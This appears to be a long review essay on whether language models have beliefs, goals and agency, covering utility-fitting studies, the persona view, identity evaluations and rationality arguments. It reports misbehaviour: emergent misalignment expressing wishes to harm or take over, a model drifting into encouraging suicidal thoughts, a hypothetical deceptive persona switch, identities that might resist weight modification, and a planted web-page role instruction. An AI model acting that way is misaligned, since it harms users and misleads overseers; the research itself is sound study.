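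The other reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the different outputs. A model that agrees with two people who contradict each other may be trying to please both, and its statements may not match its beliefs. This is plausible for flattery, but it doesn't explain why a reworded request should lead to a different ticket, since the same ticket would please the traveller either way. Also, most of the evidence about a model's beliefs is what it writes, so the more often we say that it asserts what it doesn't believe, the less we can use its behaviour to test any claim about its beliefs.

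Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have beliefs and desires, but they are more confident that models have internal states that represent the world. They think the question may be easier to answer for representationalists, who hold that beliefs are internal states with the right causal role, because researchers can inspect every number in a network, which no one can do with a brain.

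Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that inspecting a model's internals will be enough. A common method is to train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts some feature of the input, such as whether a sentence is true, from the model's internal activity alone. One early truth probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on negated ones. Later probes have done better.

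But even a good truth probe might not distinguish belief from what Bratman calls acceptance, which means acting as if something is settled without necessarily believing it. A barrister can accept that her client is innocent while preparing the defence, and drop the assumption when she gets home. According to Friedman and Duede, philosophers separate the two by changing the context and the stakes, because acceptance varies with them and belief should respond only to evidence. For instance, we might test whether an assistant that treats a timetable as correct when someone asks casually still treats it as correct before buying a non-refundable ticket. If Friedman and Duede are right, examining the network's internals can supplement tests of consistency but can't replace them.

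Desire raises a similar problem. Friedman and Duede discuss Cappelen and Dever's argument that models have desires. The argument lists eight marks of desire, and a system must meet enough of them to qualify. One is a disposition to act in ways the system believes will bring about what it desires, and another is that relevant information captures its attention. Researchers can test both by varying the situation. A third, a disposition to feel pleasure when the desire seems satisfied, is much harder to test in a language model.

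### Measuring goal-directedness

A test of goals needs some way to say how well a goal fits. MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better a utility function predicts a system's choices than chance does. A utility function U gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options that serve the goal better. For a single choice among n options, the measure is

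G = max over β of Σ_a π(a) × [log₂ p_β(a) − log₂(1/n)]

where p_β(a) = exp(β U(a)) / Σ_b exp(β U(b))

Here π(a) is how often the system chooses option a, and p_β(a) is how often it would choose a if it pursued U with strength β. The formula for p_β is the one that turns token scores into probabilities, with β in place of 1/T. The measure uses the β that fits best. Base-2 logarithms give a result in bits.

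Suppose a site offers four suitable trains, and U is 1 for the cheapest and 0 for the others. An assistant that picks the cheapest 90% of the time is best fitted by a β that gives the cheapest a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.033. Its score is

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.033 / 0.25) ≈ 1.66 − 0.29 ≈ 1.37 bits

An assistant that always picks the cheapest of four options scores 2 bits, the maximum. One that picks it half the time scores only 0.21 bits, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

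A low score can mean that the system doesn't have the goal, or that it has the goal but isn't good enough at the task. To help separate these explanations, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) compares what a model does with what its measured abilities would allow. For example, if an assistant's scores on separate tests of reading timetables and comparing fares imply that it could find the cheapest train 85% of the time, and guessing would succeed 25% of the time, then an assistant that succeeds 55% of the time has achieved half of the improvement over chance that its skills allow. Lack of ability is then a less likely explanation for the shortfall, but still a possible one, because a system may have each skill and be bad at combining them.

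Another approach is to change the situation so that a different action serves the goal. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) tests for intentions by checking whether a model takes an action only when the goal requires it. On this test, some models showed consistent intentions to be helpful and harmless, and none consistently intended unethical means to an end. Llama models tended to choose unethical means even when they weren't needed. A simple count of unethical choices might have suggested that these models were determined to achieve a goal, but they may only have reasoned poorly or been more tolerant of unethical behaviour.

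Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that measures of this kind depend on the observer. For example, if the Leeds assistant always takes the first train in a list sorted by price, it scores the full 2 bits both for wanting a low fare and for wanting the top of the list. An observer who considered only the first goal would find perfect evidence for it. If the site shuffled the trains, the score for wanting a low fare would fall to 0, while the score for wanting the top of the list would stay at 2. The maximum score also depends on which options the observer counts. Including four coaches that the assistant never books would raise it from 2 bits to 3 with no change in the assistant's behaviour.

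The objection shows that a score means little unless we know which goals and options were used to calculate it. Observers can reduce this problem by comparing rival goals in situations where those goals favour different actions. The result still depends on which rival goals they consider, but most evidence for any explanation is limited in the same way.

### Utility Engineering

Researchers can ask a model to compare many outcomes and check whether any single ranking fits its answers, without choosing one goal in advance. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* with more than twenty models, from very small open-weight ones to GPT-4o. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", then showed them to each model in pairs and asked which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

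With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, so software chose which to ask about, favouring pairs whose estimated values were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. In most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times at temperature 1. They also swapped the order of the two outcomes and pooled the answers to estimate the probability that the model would choose x over y.

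They then fitted a random-utility model. Each outcome has a value that varies from one comparison to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The outcome with the higher value on that occasion wins, so

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. With variances of 2, it should do so only about 69% of the time.

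The method therefore allows answers to vary from run to run and checks whether their frequencies are consistent with one another. A model that chooses x over y in 60% of runs can be fully coherent in this sense, but a user who always predicts x will still be wrong 40% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. No ranking can represent such preferences, and in principle a trader could exploit them by charging for each swap. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples of options, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. More capable models, as measured by the multiple-choice exam MMLU, also expressed more definite preferences, and utilities fitted to some of their choices predicted the rest more accurately.

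Several other results support the same conclusion. Larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average value of its possible results, as standard decision theory requires. This also held when the question did not state the probabilities. For example, their value for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of their values for individual candidates winning. In 20 small scenarios, the larger models valued a starting position according to where it was likely to lead. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by having hard work lower the chance of promotion. Probes could also predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models.

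These are all comparisons between descriptions, so the researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, but in many cases they named a different one. This is the closest the study comes to predicting ordinary behaviour, although it still tested only what the models said they would do.

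The study attracts most attention for what the models seemed to value. To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of N units of each good X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

Setting two curves equal gives an exchange rate. On this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

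A modest difference in utility can produce an exchange rate of ten. If both curves have a slope of 1, a constant gap of 2.3 between them gives a rate of ten, because ln(10) is about 2.3. With slopes of 0.5, the same gap would give a rate of about a hundred. The rates therefore depend heavily on how steeply utility rises with the number of lives, and they are less reliable than the ranking.

Other findings were partly reassuring. Larger models were strongly averse to gaining power by coercion. They were also less favourable to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models resist changes to their values. Larger models also had more similar utilities, perhaps because their training data overlap. If that similarity extends to behaviour, experience with one large model should help a user predict another.

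### Option order, forced choice and neutrality

A coherent ranking is of limited use if it changes with the wording. Mazeika and colleagues tested this in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the questions and relabelling the options. They also inserted long stretches of unrelated code before the questions. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated in every test. This is good evidence that the ranking isn't specific to one prompt. But the correlations compare average utilities across many outcomes, so they can stay high even if answers to particular questions change.

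The order of the options affected individual answers. When models had no clear preference, they often gave the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. GPT-4o tended to choose "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't give them that option. In their example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both.

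That pattern suggests a real preference, with near-indifference around $3,000. They add that pooling the two orders, so that "always A" becomes a 50–50 split, makes the fitted utilities predict other choices much better. But a simple bias towards the letter A that outweighs weak preferences but not strong ones would produce the same results. The data therefore show that order effects are compatible with preferences, but not that the model is using the letter to express anything.

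Pooling a model's choices across different orders of the options is a sensible way to estimate its ranking, but an assistant booking a train for someone gets the options in only one order. If it always picks the first of two similar trains, the pooled result gives each train an equal chance of being picked, even though the order of the list fully determines the choice.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found larger effects when they looked at individual ways of presenting a question. They gave 180 questions from international opinion surveys to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two other large models. In one test they reversed the order of the answers, and in another they asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. Both changes shifted the models' answers, often by more than the standard deviation between countries in human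 responses to the same survey.

Khan and colleagues also had models judge pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express contrasting cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating had a large effect on preferences between long-term and short-term outlooks (0.77 on their measure), but an effect of only 0.015 on preferences about hierarchy, which was not statistically significant. A request for reasons may be relevant, since working through a decision can properly change it. The order of survey answers is more clearly irrelevant. But people's answers also respond to survey design, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, so the results don't by themselves set models apart from people, whom we already treat as having beliefs.

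Khan and colleagues challenge *Utility Engineering* most directly by asking GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries, presenting every pair in both orders. With a four-point scale that had no neutral answer, its answers ranked the countries, as in the earlier study. With a five-point scale that included "No preference", GPT-4o chose that answer in 100% of comparisons, so every country received the same score. They conclude that such answers are largely constructed in response to how the question is asked, and do not reveal stable internal preferences.

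The neutral answers don't show what GPT-4o would do if it had to choose. Developers train models to avoid ranking people by nationality, and a model could give the approved answer whenever it is available while still favouring some nationalities when forced to choose. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny such preferences if asked outright. But a person who is indifferent and has to choose will still pick something, perhaps because of a trivial association, and reporting that choice as a willingness to trade ten lives for one would be misleading.

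## The view that goals belong to the character a model plays

On the second view of language models, the network can produce many speakers, and beliefs and goals belong to whichever speaker it is producing at the time. The network is like a novelist who writes a diplomat who refuses to rank nationalities and a bigot who ranks them. No one concludes that the novelist holds contradictory opinions. GPT-4o's answers about the value of lives are less puzzling on this view, because they don't all have to come from one mind.

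### From simulators to a selected character

Much of the text that networks learn from is by or about people, so predicting how it continues often means predicting what a particular person would do. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story from a pre-trained model, which has learned only to continue text. In the story, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story well, a model needs to track what David wants and what Linda doesn't know, but it doesn't need to want the job itself.

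In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, a writer using the name Janus called the model a simulator and the speakers it produces "simulacra". *The Artificial Self* (Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, 2026) credits Janus with this framing, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues with developing it for academic readers. Shanahan's group describes a chatbot's behaviour as role play, which lets us say that the character believes something without saying that the network does.

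The model may not have settled on one character. Suppose a user asks it to think of an animal for her to guess. Unless the model writes the animal down in its working, the text doesn't record a choice, and a second run from the same point may end with a different animal. Similarly, several characters may fit everything said so far in a conversation, and which one the model plays can depend on the next few words.

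Marks and colleagues call their version the persona selection model, using "persona" to mean a character. In pre-training, the network learns to simulate many characters. Developers then present each conversation as a script with lines for a user and an "Assistant", and train the network on the Assistant's lines. If training rewards a particular reply to a message, the Assistant becomes more like the sort of character who would reply that way. Users of the product then mostly interact with this character.

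*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this view inside three open-weight models. The researchers prompted each model to play 275 roles, averaged its internal activity for each role, and looked for the direction in which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical figures such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The models' ordinary assistant behaviour lay almost at the consultant end. A similar direction exists in models that have had only pre-training, where it favours helpful human types such as coaches. So later training seems to have drawn on a kind of character the network had already learned.

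Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, proposes a variant in which the model has only one goal of its own, which is to make good moves in a conversation. He takes the intentional stance and deliberately gives models the benefit of the doubt. ChatGPT told him that Balzac married in Berdychiv, Ukraine, and then that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day. Frankish sees no practical way to predict the second answer except by ascribing beliefs to the system. He still concludes that making conversational moves is the only type of intentional action models perform. On this view, an assistant that says "I'll watch the fare" doesn't intend to watch it, only to supply a suitable next line. This fits the empty promises that Tang and colleagues recorded.

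Frankish was writing about chatbots, which only produce text for people to read. A command to pay for a ticket might also count as a move, but a good move would then be one that buys the right ticket. In that case, we learn little from knowing that the model wants to make good moves unless we also know what the user, or the character, is trying to achieve.

### How a change of tone can change the answer

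The character view gives a new explanation of inconsistency. A feature that is irrelevant to the task may still be evidence about which character is speaking, and so may change how the model behaves.

Suppose a network has learned two speakers who might answer the traveller's request for the cheapest train to Leeds before ten. A careful clerk picks the cheapest suitable train 95% of the time. An obliging friend glances at the list and picks it 50% of the time. Before taking the tone of the message into account, the network gives the clerk a probability of 0.8 and the friend 0.2. In the text it learned from, people used slang in 5% of their messages to clerks and 40% of their messages to friends. (I.e. slang is eight times as common with friends. All these numbers are invented.) If the traveller writes "need cheapest train leeds b4 10 fri lol", Bayes' rule gives

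P(clerk | slang) = (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40) = 0.04 / 0.12 ≈ 0.33

The chance that she gets the cheapest train is then

0.33 × 0.95 + 0.67 × 0.50 ≈ 0.65

Without slang, the clerk's probability is 0.76 / 0.88, or about 0.86, and her chance of the cheapest train is about 0.89. The tone carries no information about fares, but it has changed the result by 24 percentage points. Each character behaves consistently, and the inconsistency comes from the shift between them.

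The same mechanism can produce differences between runs. If the model happens to sample "No worries!" as its first words, it becomes even more likely to play the friend for the rest of the reply.

The calculation also shows how training could narrow the gap. If developers raise the clerk's starting probability from 0.8 to 0.99, the model chooses the cheapest train about 92% of the time after the slangy message and about 95% after the plain one, a gap of 3 percentage points. Networks don't necessarily carry out this calculation, but a good predictor of text should behave roughly as though it did.

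### What the character view predicts

The first view predicts behaviour from a system's goals, but the character view is better at predicting which goals a given piece of training will produce. Marks and colleagues discuss a result known as emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Writing insecure code doesn't require such a desire, but someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training is evidence for a malicious character. In a stranger case, a model that had learned to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, as a speaker in the nineteenth century might.

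The view also suggests a remedy, which is to have the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Writing it then no longer suggests malice, and the model does not become broadly misaligned. This is good evidence for the character view, because the code is the same with or without the request and only what it implies about the speaker changes.

The change of character is usually partial. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked three models with emergent misalignment 24 open-ended questions, 50 times each. Misaligned answers rose from 0% to between 6% and 12.6%, depending on the model. A user could have many ordinary conversations with such a model before encountering the other character.

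Some odd remarks also make more sense on this view. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. That promise fits poorly with any sensible goal we might ascribe to an AI running a shop, but a human shopkeeper might say something like it.

We can invent a character to fit almost any behaviour, just as we can attribute a desire to a lectern, so a character is useful as an explanation only if it predicts something further. In the booking example, runs that open with "No worries!" should also be more likely to overlook a cheaper ticket, and perhaps to forget to check for engineering works. If runs that open formally make these mistakes just as often, saying that the model plays a clerk in some runs and a friend in others doesn't help explain its behaviour.

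Many irrelevant features are also poor evidence of character. It is hard to imagine a character who would prefer an outcome because it is labelled A, as GPT-4o often did in *Utility Engineering*. Marks and colleagues discuss other behaviour that is hard to attribute to a character. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered no, and then corrected itself. Researchers have also found strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues think the network is still trying to portray the Assistant in these cases, but badly, like an actor given contradictory stage directions or an author writing while drunk.

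That may be right, but then we can't use the view to predict these failures. A wrong ticket is also just as bad for the traveller whether the model played a careless character or played a careful one badly. The view works best for tone, setting and apparent speaker, and much less well for layout and list order.

### Whose beliefs are they?

If beliefs belong to the character, a model playing Charles Darwin might assert things that the network represents as false. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this by having Llama 3.3 70B speak as 15 characters from the past, ten real people and five types of person typical of their period. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. They then applied a truth probe to the network's internal activity, with its scores scaled so that false statements average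 0 and true ones average 1.

A prompt made the model identify as the character every time but barely changed the network's representation of what was true. Training on 300 question-and-answer pairs in the character's voice had the same result. A more thorough method, which Sturgeon and colleagues call Open Character Training, changed that representation more. It starts from a written description of the character's voice and outlook, trains the model to prefer answers in character over its usual ones, and then trains it on descriptions of itself as that character.

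They also wrote some of the false claims into the conversation as the model's own statements and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another test, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

| Training | Shift towards "true" on the probe | Stood by the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character questions and answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
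| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different false statements, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may also pick up how likely a statement is to appear in text. Even light role play had some effect on the probe's scores, which were higher for falsehoods the character would have accepted than for ones it would have rejected.

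The first two rows still differ in how well the character's beliefs predict the model's answers. The lightly trained model sounds like its character, but under mild pressure its answers mostly stop matching the character's beliefs. Someone who predicted its next answer from what Darwin believed would often be wrong. After more thorough training, the same prediction would be right more often than not, so how well the intentional stance works on a character depends on how the developer produced it.

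### Weights, instance, character or system

Even if goals belong to the character, it remains unclear what the traveller is dealing with. Besides the candidates that Forethought named for a deal (the weights, one instance or many together), *The Artificial Self* lists the character, a line of successive models, and the whole system of model, tools, prompts and memory. Frankish rejects the model in the abstract because abstract things don't cause anything. He assumes that the agent is a physical running copy, though he allows that it might be as short-lived as a single chat.

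The traveller can reasonably focus on the instance, the character or the whole system, depending on what she wants to predict. Only this instance has been told which night she booked the hotel. She can hope to meet the same character again in tomorrow's conversation. Whether a ticket gets bought depends on the whole system, including the payment software. Her predictions go wrong when she relies on the wrong one, for example if she expects a new instance to know about the hotel because the character seems familiar.

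What a model takes itself to be may also affect how it behaves. *The Artificial Self* points out that a system that identifies with its weights might resist having them modified, while one that identifies with a character might try to get its conversations into the training data for the next model. For a system that identifies with the whole line of models, being replaced by a successor is more like growing older than dying. The paper reports that telling a model to adopt a different coherent identity can change how it acts as much as giving it different goals. If so, a paragraph in a developer's hidden instructions could make a user's predictions wrong even when the task stays the same.

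*models differ in identity propensities*, a post from the same project, reports two experiments on how models rate such identities. In the first, each of 15 models received one of seven descriptions of itself as its instructions, then rated switching to each of the others from −2 to +2. Every pairing ran ten times, with the options in random order. The description of the model as its weights averaged 0.59, and the description of it as a character averaged 0.58. A complete rewording of the weights description also scored 0.58, so the models were responding to its meaning. A list of behavioural rules scored −0.96, and a version of the weights description with contradictions added scored −1.72.

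The second experiment used 13 models and six coherent identities, similar to the candidates above. Models chose to keep their assigned identity in 75% to 96% of trials. Models told that they were a single conversation rated that identity 4.95 out of 5, and those told that they were a character rated that identity 4.96. Models told only their name and that they were an AI assistant chose to switch 84% of the time, and 11 of the 13 then rated the character identity highest. Depending on the model, the assigned identity accounted for 15% to 55% of the variation in ratings, and the appeal of the identity offered accounted for 22% to 55%.

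So what a model says about its own nature depends heavily on what someone has just told it. But the experiments measured ratings, and a model that rates its assigned identity highly might act the same way under a different one. The preference for coherence is also less firm than it looks, since a follow-up, *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, found that models can keep preferring a contradictory identity when offered a coherent one. This effect was weaker in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 than in less capable models. Models may prefer their assigned identity partly because they are deferring to the instructions.

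### How well the trained character holds

A model that keeps its assistant identity when asked a single question may lose it over a long conversation. Lu and colleagues tracked how far models moved from the assistant end of their scale as conversations went on. Models stayed close to that end during coding, how-to questions and other bounded tasks, but reliably moved away from it when users disclosed emotional distress or pressed them to reflect on their own workings. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it was encouraging suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues conclude that training only "loosely tethers" models to the assistant character.

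Software reduced the drift by keeping the models' internal activity within its normal range along this scale. Harmful and bizarre replies became less common, and the models' abilities did not suffer. This suggests that the drift helps cause the bad behaviour.

These results are fairly reassuring for someone who only wants to book a train ticket, but less so if she first spends an hour talking to the assistant about a bereavement. Although her grief has no bearing on fares, the character that answers may be quite different from the one that answered last week. She could not have discovered this inconsistency across contexts from her earlier bookings.

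Drift can also happen without a person present. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which LLaMA-2-70B, talking to itself, drifted significantly within eight rounds. It also cites a study in which instructions that encouraged debate made characters less stable when several models talked together. Newer models may hold their character better than LLaMA-2, which is old, or the three open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 that Lu and colleagues used. There is a hint of this in the identity ratings, where newer models were generally more selective about which identities they would accept. But each rating was given in a single reply, so it is weak evidence of how a model behaves a hundred replies into a conversation.

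### Whether a stable character is an agent

If a developer did train a character that hardly drifted, the result might be an agent or only a very good portrayal of one. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* describes a debate about this between the philosopher David Chalmers and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. Chalmers holds that Claude "realizes" the assistant, i.e. makes it real, rather than role-playing it. Lindsey points out that the same network can write John F. Kennedy's lines in a dialogue, and that it would be odd to say it realizes Kennedy.

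The post replies that the two characters get different feedback from the world. If a simulated Kennedy tries to sign a cheque or phone his wife, nothing happens. If an assistant says it will run some code, it can run it and get the result back. This feedback gives the network evidence that it is an AI assistant and plenty of evidence that it isn't Kennedy.

This view seems right for present purposes. If the character says that it will book the 06.33 and a ticket for the 06.33 arrives, the traveller gains nothing by calling the booking fictional. A stable character connected to tools can be an agent, in the predictive sense, even if the underlying network has no goals.

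But the character's goals may not account for everything the system does. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide what to ask for. Heads means a harmless question about dice, and tails means a program to help poison a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, although it was writing the user's words rather than the Assistant's. The pre-trained version of the model put the chance of heads at around 50% in most variants of the test. Perhaps the Assistant's preferences affect what the model writes for other speakers, or perhaps the network has acquired preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues don't think the result settles the matter.

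They also describe how a system could deceive people without containing a dishonest character. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play Alice except when someone mentions those Olympics, and then switch to Bob, who truthfully says he doesn't know. A user who studied both characters closely would find both truthful and still get a misleading answer. To predict that answer, she would need to know the rule for switching, which is a fact about the network.

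Even without switching, a character can describe its goals consistently but fail to act on them together. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, distinguish between talking like a stable self and being organised like one. An agent's commitments may each appear at some point while it works without all being in force at any one step. The booking assistant might mention the low fare while searching, the ten o'clock deadline while comparing trains and the Friday hotel while summarising its plan. From the transcript, it would seem to care about all three. But if the deadline has dropped out of its context by the time it pays, it may buy the cheapest Friday ticket even though that train arrives at noon.

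## The view that language models are not agents in the ordinary sense

If a booking assistant can list all its commitments and still buy a ticket that breaks one of them, calling it an agent may give the traveller false confidence. People who take this third view can accept that a model plans, uses tools and often gets things done, and doesn't just pass on what others have written, as a printing press does. But they worry that predicting an agent from its goals depends on assumptions that language models don't reliably meet, such as that it will still be the same agent tomorrow.

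### Four properties that undermine identity

In *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) set out four conditions that something must meet before we can ascribe goals to it. We must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings (identifiability). It must stay the same to some degree during one session (continuity) and from one session to the next (persistence). Its actions and our descriptions of it must not contradict one another (consistency). Perrier and Bennett argue that four properties of language models threaten these conditions, and that memory and tools reduce the problem without removing it.

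Language models are stateless, which threatens their continuity and persistence as agents. The weights keep no record of a conversation, so a new instance has only the information about it that is supplied as text. Memory files can supply some of this text, but the model's output can still contradict them. These files also make it harder to tell one agent from another, because two assistants can share a file and one assistant can switch between several.

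Models are also stochastic, so if an instance picks the quiet coach, we can't tell from a single run whether the choice reflects a stable trait or chance.

Perrier and Bennett call models semantically sensitive because small changes in wording can add up to very different outputs, which threatens consistency. The instructions that define an assistant's role may also have less influence as the context grows. An assistant told at the start to keep costs down might follow that instruction less closely after forty messages.

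Finally, everything reaches the model as text, which Perrier and Bennett call linguistic intermediation. A rail clerk can tell her employer's instructions from a poster on the station wall, but a model receives its role, the traveller's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens. If the page includes the sentence "You are an assistant that only books first class", the model may take on that role. Part of the environment has then changed the agent, which makes the boundary between them hard to draw.

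Some of these properties are stronger evidence against agency than others. The weights are stateless, but the traveller deals with the weights, harness and memory, which together have a lasting state. Randomness depends partly on how the model is run, since Horace He's routines made a thousand runs identical, though they ran more slowly. Sensitivity to wording is harder to dismiss, because it remains when the randomness is removed. The mixing of instructions with observations seems most unlike anything in ordinary agents.

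Perrier and Bennett acknowledge that people and companies change too, but they reply that a person persists however others describe her, and a company persists through legal practice, whereas a model's role depends on the text that sets it up. They also conjecture that making models more stable would make them less versatile. They offer no measurements to support this conjecture, and accept that how much trouble the four properties cause is largely an empirical question.

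### Measuring whether an agent stays the same

Perrier and Bennett therefore want developers to test identity before, during and after deployment. They define five measures in *Agent Identity Evals* (2025).

| Measure | What the tester does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | Starts the assistant many times from the same instructions and asks what it is | Share of answers that match one expected description |
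| Continuity | Asks about something from earlier in the session | Share of correct answers |
| Consistency | Asks the same question in several wordings | Share of pairs of answers that agree |
| Persistence | Asks about goals and plans in successive sessions | Closeness of each answer to the next |
| Recovery | Pushes the assistant off course, then corrects it | Share of the drift that the correction removes |

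If five wordings of the Leeds request lead to four bookings for the 06.33 and one for the 07.03, six of the ten pairs of bookings agree, so the consistency score is 0.6. If a misleading message moves the assistant's description of itself a distance of 0.5 from the original, and a correction reduces that distance to 0.1, the recovery score is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8.

The persistence score doesn't reflect the size of a change when a test has only two sessions. It divides the change between successive sessions by the largest change between any two sessions in the test. With only two sessions, these are the same number, so the score is close to 0 whether the assistant has changed one word or its whole plan. In Perrier and Bennett's simulations, agents' descriptions of themselves moved away from the starting description as the conversation went on, but an assistant can describe itself differently and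 still buy the same ticket.

In their 2026 work on commitments that are never all present at once, Perrier and Bennett add two scores, weak and strong persistence, that software can compute from a log. Suppose the fare, the deadline and the hotel night each enter the context at some step in nine bookings out of ten, but are all there at the same step in only four. Weak persistence is then 0.9 and strong persistence is 0.4. Even a high strong score doesn't guarantee that the assistant had all three in context when it paid, because the score counts a booking if they were together at any step. A later benchmark, *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), tests whether deployed systems both recite and act on an explicit description of their identity, and reports that models selectively left out some parts.

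### Dutch books and money pumps

Better software might improve all these scores, but in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Simon Goldstein argues that more computing power and data would not make models ideally rational. Goldstein, who with Levinstein left open whether models have beliefs and desires, bases his argument on two standard tests of rationality.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone accepts one at a time, although together they guarantee a loss. To apply Goldstein's numbers to a football match, suppose a model gives Leeds a 30% chance of winning, a 40% chance of drawing, and a 30% chance of winning or drawing. The last figure should be 70%. A bookmaker sells the model a bet on a win for £30 and a bet on a draw for £40, each paying £100. He also pays the model £30 for a bet that pays him £100 if Leeds win or draw. The model has now paid £70 and received £30. If Leeds win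 or draw, the model collects £100 and pays the bookmaker £100. If Leeds lose, no bet pays out. The model loses £40 in every case.

A money pump exploits preferences that go in a circle. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. It starts with A, then pays $1 to swap A for C, $1 to swap C for B, and $1 to swap B for A. It now has A again but is $3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the swaps.

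### From the most probable answer to circular choices

An ideally rational agent works out how good each option is, given its beliefs and desires, and takes the best. A language model assigns probabilities to possible texts, including descriptions of actions, and software picks one of the probable ones. Goldstein shows how this can produce circular choices. Let A, B and C be three trains, and suppose the model's answers reflect these probabilities over ways of ranking them:

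| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

When someone asks the model to choose between A and B, it gives A a probability of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, because two of the rankings put A ahead. The probability of choosing B over C is also 0.6, and the probability of choosing C over A is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. If the software always takes the most probable answer, the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. This circle comes from taking a majority separately for each pair, not from a fault in any one ranking. Majority votes among people can produce circles for the same reason.

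The football odds go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.4 to the view that a win is 30% likely and a draw 40%, 0.3 to the view that they are 10% and 20% likely, and 0.3 to the view that they are 20% and 10% likely. Its most probable answers are 30% for a win and 40% for a draw. But its most probable answer for "win or draw" is also 30%, because the second and third views both give that figure and have a combined probability of 0.6. Someone who was unsure between the three views could instead take their weighted average, which gives 21% for a win, 25% for a draw and 46% for either, so the figures add up.

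One of the two assumptions Goldstein needs is that the model's probabilities for different sentences fit together in meaning, so that "yes" to "Is A true?" is as likely as "no" to "Is A not true?" A model could break this rule and make its answer about "A or B" agree with its answers about A and B. Goldstein thinks training works against this, because those answers would predict human text less well.

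He also assumes that the model is unsure enough about which ranking to use. If one ranking had a probability above a half, the model's choice in every pair would follow that ranking, and its preferences would not be circular. Drawing answers at random makes the problem worse, since a model that gives some probability to two different rankings can pay to swap B for A in one run and pay to swap back in the next.

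Circles are possible, but how often they occur depends on how unsure models are. If each choice were drawn at random using the probabilities in the table, 28% of sets of three choices would form a circle (0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28). In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models produced circles in less than 1% of sets, so their rankings seem much more settled than those in the example.

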